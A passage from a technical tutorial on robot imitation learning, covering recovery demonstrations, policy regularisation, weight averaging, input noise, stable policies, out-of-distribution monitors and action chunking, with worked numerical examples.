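p + (1 − p)r·p + ((1 − p)r)²·p + … = p/(1 − (1 − p)r).

If a robot succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a step and can't recover from failures, it completes five such steps in a row only 8% of the time. If it can recover and try again after 90% of failures, it completes each step 94% of the time and all five 72% of the time. Achieving the same result without retries would mean cutting the failure rate of a single attempt from 40% to about 6%.

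The formula treats retries as independent. But a cloned policy that misjudges a cup in a certain position may miss it the same way every time, and then retrying doesn't help. This is less likely if the robot retries from slightly different familiar states.

### What RaC achieved, and at what cost

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and on one in simulation. The real robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up, sealed an airtight container by snapping down four tabs, and packed a burger into a takeaway box. The simulated robot assembled three blocks. Each real-world evaluation had 60 trials, and each simulated one had 100.

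On the shirt task, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of trials (47 of 60) with 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 ordinary demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimated at about 89 hours by assuming one minute per demonstration. The 95% interval for RaC's rate is roughly 66% to 87%, so the two success rates do not differ reliably, but RaC used much less data.

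Recovery data may not explain all of that difference, since the two systems also used different robots and policies. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues compared RaC with collecting more ordinary demonstrations of the shirt task and found that RaC was at least twice as data-efficient. This gain is smaller than the one in the cross-system comparison, but it is better evidence for the collection method.

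RaC also outperformed HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over but doesn't have to return the robot to a familiar state first. In the simulated task, the data contained one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery when this return was required, and three to ten when it wasn't. Without the requirement, recoveries also became rarer in later rounds. In the same task, ending the episode after each intervention gave better results than letting the clone continue, for the same amount of data.

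A higher share of recoveries worked better in these comparisons, but Hu and colleagues did not vary that share in steps, so the best share remains unclear. They also report that success rose roughly linearly with the average number of recoveries in successful runs, and they compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. This is a correlation across training rounds, and later clones had also trained on more data of every kind, which could have improved their first attempts too. To measure the contribution of retries, one could count how many runs of a single clone succeed only after a failed attempt.

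RaC takes more work per recovery than staging does. Each round requires a working clone, a robot to run it, a person to watch, and new training, and the real-world tasks took between 6 and 10 rounds. The data budget also excludes runs that need no intervention, even though someone has to watch them. Staged recoveries need only one recording session, which can happen before any training. It therefore makes sense to stage predictable failures first and reserve interventions on the clone's own rollouts for unexpected ones.

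### Corrective labels from a learned model

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, avoid both staging and supervision. They create recovery labels from ordinary demonstrations alone, using a learned model f̂(s, a) of how much action a changes state s:

1. Train f̂ on the recorded states, actions and next states. Penalise it where a small change in the state changes its prediction too sharply.
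2. Take a recorded state s* and the expert's action a* in that state. Find another state s from which the same action would lead to s*, by solving s + f̂(s, a*) = s*. This gives what they call a BackTrack label.
3. Alternatively, add a small random change Δ to the expert's action and find a state from which the changed action leads to the next recorded state. This gives a DisturbedAction label, for which s + f̂(s, a* + Δ) = s*ₙₑₓₜ.
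4. Add the new states and their actions to the training data.

For example, suppose a robot hand moves 1 centimetre forward per step, and each action adds to its position. The expert goes from (10, 0) to (11, 0), where the second number is the sideways position, measured to the left. If Δ is 0.3 centimetres to the right, the changed action is (1, −0.3). To reach (11, 0) with this action, the hand must start at (10, 0.3). The new example therefore pairs a position 0.3 centimetres too far left with an action that brings the hand back to the path.

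A label like this is feasible only if the model is right about a state that the robot never visited. For a BackTrack label, Ke and colleagues prove that the model's error there is at most

ε + (K₁ + K₂)d,

where ε is the error at the recorded state and d is the distance between the two states. K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly the effect of an action changes with the state, in the real system and in the model. With ε = 0.1 millimetres and K₁ = K₂ = 0.1, the bound is 0.7 millimetres for a state 3 millimetres away, but 6.1 millimetres for one 3 centimetres away. The labels are therefore most reliable close to the demonstrations.

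The bound also requires smooth motion, and contact often makes motion abrupt. When a peg reaches a hole, a millimetre's difference can determine whether it goes in or hits the rim. CCIL discards regions where the motion is abrupt when it generates labels. It can help a robot hand that has drifted on its way to a cup, but it is unlikely to help the robot recover from dropping the cup or jamming a peg. *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (2024), a later application, depends on the same two conditions, a locally continuous model and labels with reasonable error bounds.

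Ke and colleagues tested CCIL on 14 simulated tasks, including drone flight, walking and tabletop manipulation, and report that it made cloned policies more robust to disturbances. They did not focus on camera images. A camera-based policy would also need an image of each invented state.

### Generating failures along with their corrections

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, generate these pictures with a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow from a given series of actions. Their system, Dream2Fix, turns recordings of successes into failures:

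1. Find the moment when the gripper opens or closes.
2. Alter the actions around it, so that the gripper closes late, closes weakly or stays open, or the hand is off to one side.
3. Use the world model to generate a video of the altered run.
4. Work out the correction from the alteration. If the hand moved two steps too far in one direction, the correction is two steps back.

Four checks then filter the videos. A vision-language model compares each video with the original success to check whether it shows a real failure without severe distortions. A second network estimates the hand's movement from the video, and the computer compares this estimate with the recorded movement. A third estimates the joint angles so that the computer can reject videos with impossible positions or abrupt movements. Finally, tracked points reveal objects that jump, flicker or change shape. The checks removed 41.9%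 of the videos and left more than 120,000 pairs.

However, all four checks examine the failure without carrying out the correction. Reversing the alteration works only if it also reverses the consequences. If the hand was 2 centimetres off and closed beside the cup, moving it back and closing it again should work. But if the hand knocked the cup over, it will miss the cup when it makes the same correction.

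Li and colleagues used the pairs to train another vision-language model that diagnoses failures and proposes corrections, rather than to train a clone directly. Its correction accuracy, a score that gives partial credit for nearly correct proposals, was 81.3% on generated failures, compared with 19.7% for the best general-purpose model. On 100 recordings from a real robot, it fell to 47.2%, compared with 37.4% for the best general-purpose model. That model was also better at telling failures from successes, with 98% accuracy against 82%. When the new model supervised a robot policy in actual use, the recovery rate was 46%. Good performance on generated failures is therefore weak evidence of good performance on real ones.

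*RESample* (2025) adds recoveries from failures that the policy itself tends to cause. *Recova* (2026) searches for corrective behaviours in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real workspace, then verifies and refines them on physical robots. Physical tests check feasibility more directly than judging a video does, but they take robot time.

In Recova's evaluation on four real tasks, experience collected at four robot workstations raised the average success rate by 53.7 percentage points to 77.5%, and the recovery skills added another 10 points. On one task, the share of human interventions fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth. The system also uses human demonstrations, so the larger gain doesn't come from synthetic recoveries alone.

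### More states, but consistent actions

All these methods widen the range of states in the training data, which helps only if the expert acts consistently in those states. If operators respond to the same situation in different ways, the clone needs many examples to learn what to do, and recovery states usually have the fewest. As with any mistake in the classical bound, inconsistency does more harm early in a task because it can affect more steps.

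Experiments from 2023 separated the effect of state coverage from the effect of action labels by adding noise to scripted experts in two ways. In the first, the noise moved the system but left the recorded action clean, much like noise injection. In the second, the recorded action included the noise. At matching noise levels, both covered the same range of states, so any difference came from the labels.

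The simpler task was to move a point around an obstacle to a target. When trained on ten recorded runs and tested with little noise, clones succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials if the training labels were clean and in 78% to 89% if they were noisy.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to put a square nut on a peg. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three datasets, with little noise during the test. The noise levels refer to the clean-label data, and the noisy-label columns use the matching amount.

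| Noise level | 50 runs, clean labels | 50 runs, noisy labels | 200 runs, clean labels | 200 runs, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 33% | 56% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 58% | 68% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 57% | Not tested | 47% | Not tested |
| 0.4 | 30% | Not tested | 31% | Not tested |

Noisy labels did worse than clean ones at noise level 0.2 but better at 0.1, so this task gives only mixed support for the importance of consistent actions. It gives clearer evidence that more varied states help only up to a point. Even with clean labels, success rose at first and then fell as the noise spread the same number of runs over more states.

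Consistency is hard to measure in recordings by people. On the nut task, clones trained on 100 recordings each from better, average and worse operators succeeded in 36%, 12% and 2% of trials. The recordings averaged 190, 250 and 350 steps, respectively. By the measure used, the worse operators' actions varied about as little between similar states as the better operators' did, although one would expect them to vary most. This is probably because the operators grasped the nut in different places, and comparing single actions can miss such differences in strategy.

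### How much recovery data is too much

A recovery can contradict the ordinary demonstrations. Suppose that just above a cup, the gripper moves down by 1 centimetre per step in ordinary demonstrations but up at the same speed in recoveries from a missed grasp. If the two situations look alike and a fraction q of the examples are recoveries, a policy trained on squared error learns the average, a downward speed of 1 − 2q centimetres per step. The gripper then approaches at half speed when q = 0.25 and stops above the cup when q = 0.5.

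A policy that can represent both choices avoids the average, but it may still back away from a grasp that would have worked. The better remedy is to make the two situations distinguishable:

- Include the gripper's opening width in the observations, so that an empty closed gripper doesn't look like one that is about to grasp.
- Begin the retreat only once the failure is visible to the robot's own cameras.
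- Agree on one way to recover from each kind of failure, and have all operators use it.
- Cut out the pauses in which a person takes over the controls or decides what to do, because the clone will copy them as hesitation.

A clone may make errors that look deliberate, such as reaching smoothly to the side of a cup and closing the gripper, and then recover perfectly. This probably means the training targets still include the actions that led to staged failures. Collecting more recoveries in the same way would make the problem worse, so the mask that should exclude those actions needs checking first.

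None of these experiments establishes a safe share of recovery data. RaC's ratio of one recovery frame to one or two correction frames covers only the interventions. The full dataset also contains ordinary demonstrations and the clone's unaided successes, so recoveries make up a smaller share of it. It is safer to increase the share gradually and measure the success rate of first attempts separately from the recovery rate.

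For instance, suppose that extra recovery demonstrations raise r from 0 to 0.8 but lower p from 0.6 to 0.5. With unlimited retries, the success rate for the step rises from 60% to 83%. If the robot has time for only one attempt, it falls to 50%. An overall success rate would not show the drop in first-attempt success. Gao and colleagues' driving policy had a similar problem. It got better at undoing pushes, but its ordinary turns got worse on one benchmark. Once first attempts get worse, clearer labels or more ordinary demonstrations are likely to help more than further recovery demonstrations.

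## Choosing and regularising a policy so that small errors stay small

Recovery data covers only some of the states a clone might reach. Elsewhere, the clone's actions depend on how its network generalises, and two clones with the same loss can respond to the same drift in opposite ways. A policy degrades gracefully if its trajectory error stays within a modest multiple of its on-expert error and its actions get worse only gradually as it moves away from the data. For a clone that keeps the system closed-loop stable, the multiple C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) from Simchowitz and colleagues is a rough guide to what counts as modest. It doesn't depend on the length of the task, and with C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9 it is 30.

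### How accurate a clone must be near the path

A result by Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, turns this into a condition on the clone's errors. Suppose the expert keeps the system closed-loop stable, and imagine a tube of radius r around the expert's path. If the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most (1 − ρ)r/C *everywhere in the tube*, the clone never leaves the tube. The proof goes step by step:

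1. The clone starts where the expert does, so it starts inside the tube.
2. If it has stayed inside so far, none of its errors has exceeded (1 − ρ)r/C.
3. By the stability inequality, the next deviation is therefore at most C/(1 − ρ) × (1 − ρ)r/C = r.

With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, staying within 10 centimetres of the path requires action errors no larger than 1 centimetre per step. Measuring the cloned policy's error on the expert's states tests it only on the path itself. Regularisation tries to limit the error elsewhere within those 10 centimetres without new demonstrations.

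### Smoothness and why it is not enough

The cheapest option is to make the policy change slowly with the state. There are three common ways to do so:

- Weight decay adds λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ stands for the network's weights. This favours small weights.
- A gradient penalty adds β E‖∂π̂/∂x‖², which directly penalises actions that change sharply with the state.
- A Lipschitz constraint limits L, the most that the action can change per unit of change in the state. In a simple layered network, L is at most the product of the factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Four layers with a factor of 1.5 allow an L of about 5, and rescaling each factor to 1 brings L down to at most 1.

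None of these controls the direction of the response. For example, a car might keep its sideways offset x until the policy moves it, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. The policies u = −0.1x and u = 0.1x are equally smooth, but the first shrinks the offset by 10% per step and the second enlarges it by 10%. Both output zero in the middle of the lane, so if the recordings contain only that position, the two policies have the same training loss and the same smoothness penalty.

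Too strict a limit on L can also prevent recovery. If the system multiplies deviations by 1.5 per step, a policy with L = 0.3 can at best reduce the factor to 1.2, so deviations still grow. Smoothness is enough by itself only when the system is so stable that no policy within the limit can make deviations grow. For instance, with a system factor of 0.8 and L = 0.1, the combined factor always lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

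The difference between the clone and the expert matters more than the clone's own smoothness, but even a small, smooth difference can be harmful. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) considers errors that are zero at one point and change with the state at a rate of at most δ. Over T steps, such errors add at most on the order of Tδ² to the squared loss, yet in some systems the harm they cause grows exponentially with Tδ. If deviations neither shrink nor grow under the expert, a clone with δ = 0.01 can multiply a deviation by 1.01 per step, or by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

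### Averaging the weights over training

The same sensitivity makes it hard to choose a network during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights from small random batches of data, so each update is partly random. Block, Foster and colleagues cloned a neural-network expert on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using 900 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. From one update to the next, the clone's reward could change by more than half of its maximum, while the loss changed by less than 1% of its range. These swings in reward continued even with fresh expert runs at every training step, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

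Their remedy is to keep a running average θ̃ of the weights θ:

θ̃ₜ₊₁ = (1 − γₜ)θ̃ₜ + γₜθₜ₊₁.

Training continues from θ as usual, and the robot uses θ̃. With γ = 0.001, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates.

A simplified example from the same paper shows why this can matter so much. Training pulls a single parameter towards its ideal value, but each update also adds random noise in proportion to the learning rate η. The policy works if the parameter is within a certain limit of its ideal value and fails completely otherwise. With η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the parameter is typically 0.07 from its ideal value. If the limit is 0.05, almost half of the checkpoints fail. Averaging with γ = 0.0001 reduces the typical distance to 0.007, and almost no checkpoints fail.

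The table compares several interventions on Walker2d. It gives the reward in the middle half of training as a share of the expert's, and the gap between the best and worst checkpoints in that period. Each value is the median of three training runs.

| Training | Plain network: mean reward | Plain network: gap | Transformer: mean reward | Transformer: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
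| Weight decay 0.1 (default) | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Default with data augmentation at 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Default with weight averaging | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Stronger weight decay made the rollouts worse. It also raised the held-out loss, so part of the damage came from a poorer fit. With so many demonstrations, there was little overfitting for weight decay to prevent, and it may be more useful with less data. The augmentation appears to be random noise added to the recorded data, and it hurt performance even more.

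Averaging adds almost no computation, but its benefit is limited. Most of the unaveraged networks also matched the expert by the end of training, because the learning rate had fallen to zero. The average mainly protects against stopping at an unlucky checkpoint, which matters when testing every checkpoint on a real robot is impractical. The average must be updated at every training step. When Block, Foster and colleagues updated it only every 50 steps, the plain network's final reward fell to 41% of the expert's. Averaging also can't teach the policy how to respond correctly to a displacement that appears in none of the recordings.

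### Noise on the inputs

Input noise is another cheap option. During training, the computer adds a random disturbance w to each recorded state but keeps the expert's action as the label:

minimise E‖π̂(x + w) − u‖².

If w has a standard deviation of σ in every direction and the policy already fits well, this is approximately

E‖π̂(x) − u‖² + σ² E‖∂π̂/∂x‖²,

so input noise acts much like a gradient penalty. Unlike disturbing the expert, it doesn't move the system, and nobody checks whether the old action is still right.

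That omission can weaken the corrections a clone has learned. Suppose a system multiplies offsets by 1.1 per step and the expert responds with u = −0.2x, which brings the factor down to 0.9. The recorded offsets have a standard deviation of s = 10 centimetres. If both the offsets and the noise are Gaussian, the policy with the lowest squared error multiplies the expert's response by s²/(s² + σ²):

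| Input noise σ | Learned response | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20x | 0.90 |
| 5 cm | −0.16x | 0.94 |
| 10 cm | −0.10x | 1.00 |
| 20 cm | −0.04x | 1.06 |

The noise makes large offsets look like measurement errors that need no correction. This makes the training target wrong, so more demonstrations don't fix the problem.

The unchanged label is harmless if the noise is small compared with the distance over which the right action changes, or if the noise affects only irrelevant details. The label can also be right when the action is a target position. If a robot's hand is 2 centimetres too far right, the recorded command "go to this point above the cup" still brings it to the right place, whereas "move 1 centimetre forward" would preserve the offset.

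### Adding the noise again in use

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, turn input noise into a method with a guarantee. Their policy predicts short sequences of simple feedback controllers instead of plain actions. Each controller has the form

κ(x) = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are the recorded state and action. The matrix K determines how the controller responds when the real state x differs from x̄. The method, called HINT, works as follows:

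1. Find controllers that stabilise the system around each demonstration.
2. Add noise to the recorded observations and train a generative model to predict the unchanged controllers.
3. In use, add fresh noise of the same size to each observation before passing it to the model.
4. Run the predicted controllers on the real state, without the noise.

Adding noise in step 3 makes the inputs match the training data. Given a noisy observation, the model picks controllers from a demonstration that could have produced it. This demonstration may differ slightly from the one the robot is following, in which case the feedback in K steers the robot towards it. The noise also smooths sudden switches between strategies, so at an obstacle, the probability of going left changes gradually with position even if the expert's choice changes abruptly.

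Leaving out constants and some terms that grow slowly, the chance that the clone's state or action differs from the expert's by more than ε at any given time is at most

Hε + (1/ε²) × (total prediction error),

where H is the number of sequences in the task. The comparison pairs the clone's runs with the expert's as favourably as possible. For H = 20 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 0.02, but keeping the second equally small requires a total prediction error of 0.00000002. The formula therefore shows that errors need not grow exponentially, but it is too loose to predict how often a real robot will fail.

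The guarantee also assumes that the controllers in step 1 are available. A computer can calculate them from a known model of the system, and a robot arm that receives target positions already has something similar. The controllers seem to matter a great deal. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a model that learned them from one demonstration outperformed a model that learned raw actions from ten demonstrations.

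Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues also tested the extra noise on three simulated manipulation tasks, which were pushing a T-shaped block, moving a can, and putting a square nut on a peg. When the training noise was substantial, adding it again at deployment worked clearly better than omitting it. But the gain over using no noise at all was slight, and appeared mainly in the block-pushing task at low noise levels. The reported scores average the three best checkpoints, which hides the variation that weight averaging is meant to reduce.

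### Policies that are stable by construction

Instead of encouraging stability, one can restrict training to stable policies. In 2011, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard did this for robot motions with SEDS, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems. Its policy takes the hand's position x and returns a velocity, which is a mixture of linear rules centred on a goal x*:

velocity = Σₖ hₖ(x) Aₖ(x − x*).

The weights hₖ(x) are positive and add up to 1. Training fits the weights and matrices to the demonstrations, but allows only matrices for which vᵀAₖv is negative for every nonzero v. Half the squared distance to the goal then changes at the rate

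Σₖ hₖ(x) (x − x*)ᵀAₖ(x − x*) < 0,

so the hand keeps approaching the goal from wherever a push leaves it.

This guarantee restricts what the policy can imitate. A demonstration that first moves away from the goal, for example to get around a wall, breaks the rule, so the policy can't reproduce it. The hand also returns to the goal rather than to the demonstrated path, so its new route may pass through an obstacle.

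Contraction-based methods require the distance between *any two* runs to shrink, so a displaced hand converges to the motion it would have followed without the displacement. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to position, a sufficient condition is that vᵀJv ≤ −c‖v‖² for every v, with c > 0. The distance then falls at least as fast as e^(−ct). With c = 1 per second, a 10-centimetre displacement shrinks to at most 1.4 centimetres in two seconds. More flexible versions also learn the distance measure, so they can represent motions that temporarily spread apart in ordinary distance.

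These conditions apply to the planned motion, which a low-level controller then has to follow. Guaranteeing that the whole system is stable requires training with a model of how the system responds. Havens and Hu (2021) enforce stability of linear policies through matrix inequalities. For a system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ with policy u = Kx, the basic condition is that some positive definite matrix P makes (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P negative definite, so that xᵀPx falls at every step. Checking this condition requires A and B, and the guarantee may not hold if the estimates of these are wrong. The guarantee also covers only the variables in x. If x describes a robot's hand but not the cup beside it, the hand's motion can be stable and still tip over the cup.

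### Matching the expert's derivatives

A clone would respond correctly to small deviations if it copied how the expert's action changes with the state. TaSIL, short for Taylor Series Imitation Learning, adds this to the training loss. In its first-order form, the loss in each recorded state is

‖π̂(x) − π*(x)‖ + ‖∂π̂/∂x − ∂π*/∂x‖,

where π* is the expert. Higher-order versions also compare second and further derivatives. If both terms are small, the clone's error at a nearby state x + d is small too, apart from a remainder that grows with the square of d.

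Consider the earlier case in which the expert's corrections give a factor of 0.9 but the clone's error grows by 0.2 per unit of deviation, for a total of 1.1. If derivative matching reduces that 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves a remainder of 0.1e² (in metres), the deviation follows

eₜ₊₁ = 0.95eₜ + ε + 0.1eₜ².

With an error ε of 1 millimetre per step, the deviation settles at about 2 centimetres. If a push takes the system more than about 48 centimetres off course, the squared term makes the deviation grow without limit.

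For experts that keep the system stable, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a small TaSIL loss on the expert's runs guarantees a small imitation loss on the clone's own runs. If the policy class contains the expert, their bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of derivatives the clone must match depends on how robust the expert is. In simulated control tasks, adding the TaSIL loss significantly improved plain cloning, DART and DAgger.

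The derivatives are hard to get from recordings, which contain only one action per state. An expert that is a program or neural network can supply them directly. With 20 state values and 7 action values, each state has 140 first derivatives to estimate. Comparing a person's actions in two nearby states gives only a noisy estimate. If a driver's steering varies by 0.5 degrees between repeats, two measurements 10 centimetres apart give a slope with an error of about 7 degrees per metre. For a policy that sees camera images, derivatives with respect to single pixels give little information about how to respond to a sideways shift. Disturbing the expert during data collection is often a more practical way to get the same information.

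TaSIL also addresses only the shift that the policy itself causes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps TaSIL's loss and extends the method to provide distributional robustness and safety.

### Diffusion and other generative policies

A generative policy learns a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. In a diffusion policy, training adds random noise to the expert's action, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the observation. To choose an action, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until only the action remains. Engineers usually choose generative policies because they can represent several good ways of doing a task.

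They may also reduce drift when the expert has only one way of doing the task. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-dimensional version of their difficult stable system, slightly less unstable under imitation than the one in their proof. They trained each method five times on 8,192 demonstrations, ran the policies for up to 32 steps from 16 starting points, and measured the largest displacement in a direction where the expert stays at zero.

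| Policy | Displacement over the run |
|---|---|
| Plain network trained on squared error | Compounds strongly |
| Diffusion policy, one action at a time | Smaller than with the plain network |
| Noise added in training and again in use | Smaller than with the plain network |
| Diffusion policy, several actions at a time | Smaller still, with no exponential growth |
| Random actions | Larger at first, but does not accumulate |
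| Zero actions | Larger at first, but does not accumulate |

In the longer runs, random actions and no action at all beat every learned policy. The system is open-loop stable, so it stays near its resting point unless a policy's reactions drive it away. The measure ignores whether the robot does its task, so this result doesn't make random actions a useful policy.

Randomness can help, as in this one-dimensional example. Suppose xₜ₊₁ = ±1.1xₜ + uₜ, where the sign is fixed but unknown. As with the two systems that look identical in the recordings, no single smooth response works for both signs. Suppose instead that the policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x. Half the time the deviation becomes zero and stays there. Otherwise it grows by a factor of 2.2. The probability that the deviation is still nonzero after t steps is 1/2ᵗ. If the initial deviation is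 0.001 and the loss at each step is capped at 1, the expected loss at any later step never exceeds about 0.002. With a smooth deterministic policy, the loss can eventually reach 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues present this example as preliminary evidence. It does not show that a diffusion policy learns such a coin toss, and a policy that fits a deterministic expert closely may be nearly deterministic too. The strategy also produces rare large failures, which may be unacceptable on a real machine. Generative policies take longer to compute an action, and they are also subject to the instability in training. Block, Foster and colleagues mention a separate check in which Daniel Pfrommer found this instability in diffusion policies for the block-pushing task, so weight averaging is worth using with these policies too.

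### Noticing unfamiliar states

When a clone can't act sensibly far from its data, the remaining option is to notice that it is there. A simple monitor works like this:

1. Compute a score for how unfamiliar the current observation is. It can be the distance to the most similar training observations, or the disagreement between several clones from separate training runs.
2. Compute the same score on held-out demonstrations, and set a threshold that few of them exceed.
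3. If the score stays above the threshold for several steps, slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

This is practical only if false alarms are rare. If the car makes ten decisions per second and 1% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold, there will be 360 false alarms per hour. If each led to a separate six-second takeover, the length Bojarski and colleagues assumed for their simulator, the car would drive itself only 40% of the time. If one step in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, there would be 3.6 false alarms per hour and the car would drive itself 99.4% of the time. In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, so requiring several high scores in a row removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent.

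With a higher threshold, the alarm also sounds later. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% per step and the car must stay within 1 metre of its line. An alarm at 10 centimetres leaves 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds, before the car reaches that limit. An alarm at 40 centimetres leaves about one second, which is very little for a person who wasn't steering. Handing over is worthwhile when the probability of failure times the harm it would cause exceeds the harm of a takeover. If a crash is 200 times as bad as a takeover, the car should hand over whenever the risk of a crash is above 0.5%, and most alarms will turn out to have been unnecessary.

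The right response to an unfamiliar state depends on the machine. Slowing down gives the controller more time, but low speed may also be unfamiliar to a cloned policy trained only at normal speeds. Stopping is usually safe for an arm above a table, but not for a car in fast traffic. A task that needs constant balancing requires a fallback controller that keeps the system stable.

A new tablecloth can raise the monitor's unfamiliarity score without affecting the grasp, while a cup 2 centimetres out of place can disrupt the grasp but may barely change the score. Policies cloned from the same recordings can also produce the same wrong action, so comparing their outputs won't always reveal an error. The monitor therefore needs its own perturbation test, which pushes the system off course by increasing amounts and records whether the alarm comes while the fallback can still recover.

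## Predicting several actions at once

Action chunking limits the harm from a cloned policy's wrong responses to its own drift by making the policy respond less often. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, from a single observation, and the machine carries out some or all of them before the policy uses a new observation.

Two lengths need separate names. The prediction horizon H is the number of actions that the policy predicts. The executed chunk length ℓ, which is at most H, is the number that the machine carries out before the policy predicts afresh. The procedure is short:

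1. Pair each recorded observation with the expert's next H actions.
2. Train the policy to predict all H actions, for example by minimising the sum of their squared errors.
3. In use, take an observation and predict H actions.
4. Execute the first ℓ of them and throw the rest away.
5. Repeat from step 3.

If the policy executes only one action from each prediction (ℓ = 1), it plans ahead but still reacts at every step. An engineer can change ℓ without retraining, whereas increasing the number of predicted actions, H, requires training a new network.

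### ACT and Diffusion Policy

Two systems from 2023 made it common for robots to execute actions in chunks. Zhao and colleagues introduced the first, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. In its basic form, the robot observes the scene every k steps and carries out k actions before observing again, so a 400-step task with k = 100 has four decision points. Zhao and colleagues argued that this shortens the effective horizon over which errors compound. They also expected chunking to help with pauses in the demonstrations, which a policy can't time from the current state alone.

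ACT can also average overlapping chunks, a technique known as temporal ensembling. The policy then predicts a new chunk at every step, so several earlier chunks already contain a prediction for the present action. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gives the general formula:

aₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ aₜ|ₜ₋ᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where aₜ|ₜ₋ᵢ is the action for time t predicted i steps earlier, and the designer chooses the weights wᵢ. The average makes the motion smoother but slows the response to new information. If ten predictions have equal weight, a surprising observation at first changes the action by only a tenth of what the newest prediction calls for. ACT's own weights favour older predictions, which slows the response further.

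Chi and colleagues combined chunks with a diffusion model in *Diffusion Policy* (2023). Their standard setting, which *CARP* (2024) later adopted for its comparisons, predicts 16 actions and executes 8. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that as ℓ varies, both systems do badly with very short executed chunks, best with intermediate ones, and worse again with very long ones, which make the robot react too late.

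### Four explanations

Researchers have offered several reasons for this pattern. They are not mutually exclusive, but each can be tested separately.

| Explanation | How chunks would help | Evidence against it as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer decision points | The policy has fewer chances to make a fresh mistake | A policy that decides at every step does equally well |
| Pauses and hidden state | The robot carries out a whole pause or manoeuvre that the policy could not time from one image | Chunks help even when the expert has no hidden state |
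| Better representations | Predicting later actions teaches the network more useful features | Predicting long chunks helps little unless the robot also executes them |
| Stability | The system removes errors by itself while the policy is not reacting | Chunks stop helping once there is enough data from an expert without hidden state |

### How a wrong response can become harmless

The stability explanation is the least intuitive, since engineers usually stabilise a system by reacting faster. Consider a system that shrinks a deviation x by 10% per step if left alone, and to which the clone's action u is added. The next deviation is

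x′ = 0.9x + u.

The clone has learned u = 0.2x, which pushes the wrong way. If it acts at every step, a deviation of x becomes 0.9x + 0.2x = 1.1x at the next step, so the deviation grows without limit.

To predict a chunk, the clone must also account for how its actions will change the state. The later actions in a chunk therefore imply a model of the system, even if the network doesn't contain an explicit one. Suppose this model is x′ = 0.6x + u, which is also wrong. Under it, the deviation is multiplied by 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 at each step. From a deviation x, the clone therefore predicts the actions 0.2x, 0.16x, 0.128x and so on, or 0.2·0.8ⁱx for i = 0, 1, 2, ….

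Executing the first ℓ of these on the true system multiplies the deviation by

0.9^ℓ + Σᵢ 0.9^(ℓ−1−i) · 0.2 · 0.8ⁱ = 0.9^ℓ + 2(0.9^ℓ − 0.8^ℓ).

The first term is what remains of the original deviation, and the second is what the planned actions have added.

| Executed chunk length ℓ | Factor per chunk | A 1 cm deviation after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 97 cm |
| 4 | 1.15 | 5.3 cm |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.76 cm |
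| 16 | 0.50 | 0.12 cm |

The clone is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. Its planned actions shrink because it predicts that the deviation will shrink, and the true system removes most of their effect before the clone can react again. A chunk of four steps is too short for this, although it slows the deviation's growth.

### Theorem 1

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the policy executes every action it predicts, so that H = ℓ. They make three assumptions:

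- The true system is open-loop stable, with the constants C and ρ of the stability inequality.
- No policy under consideration changes its action by more than L per unit of change in the state.
- Each chunk contains the actions that some policy would take in some simulated system, and that policy keeps that system stable with the same constants. The simulated system corresponds to the implied model in the example, and it need not resemble the true one.

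According to their Proposition 3.1, the chunked clone then keeps the *true* system stable, with ρ replaced by √ρ, provided that

ℓ > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ).

Here poly(L, C) stands for a polynomial in L and C. Theorem 1 adds that for such chunk lengths

J_traj ≤ constant × J_demo,

where J_demo is now the squared error over the predicted chunks. The constant depends on L, C and ρ but not on the length of the task.

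The stability inequality shows where the logarithm comes from. Take two runs that are a distance d apart when a chunk starts:

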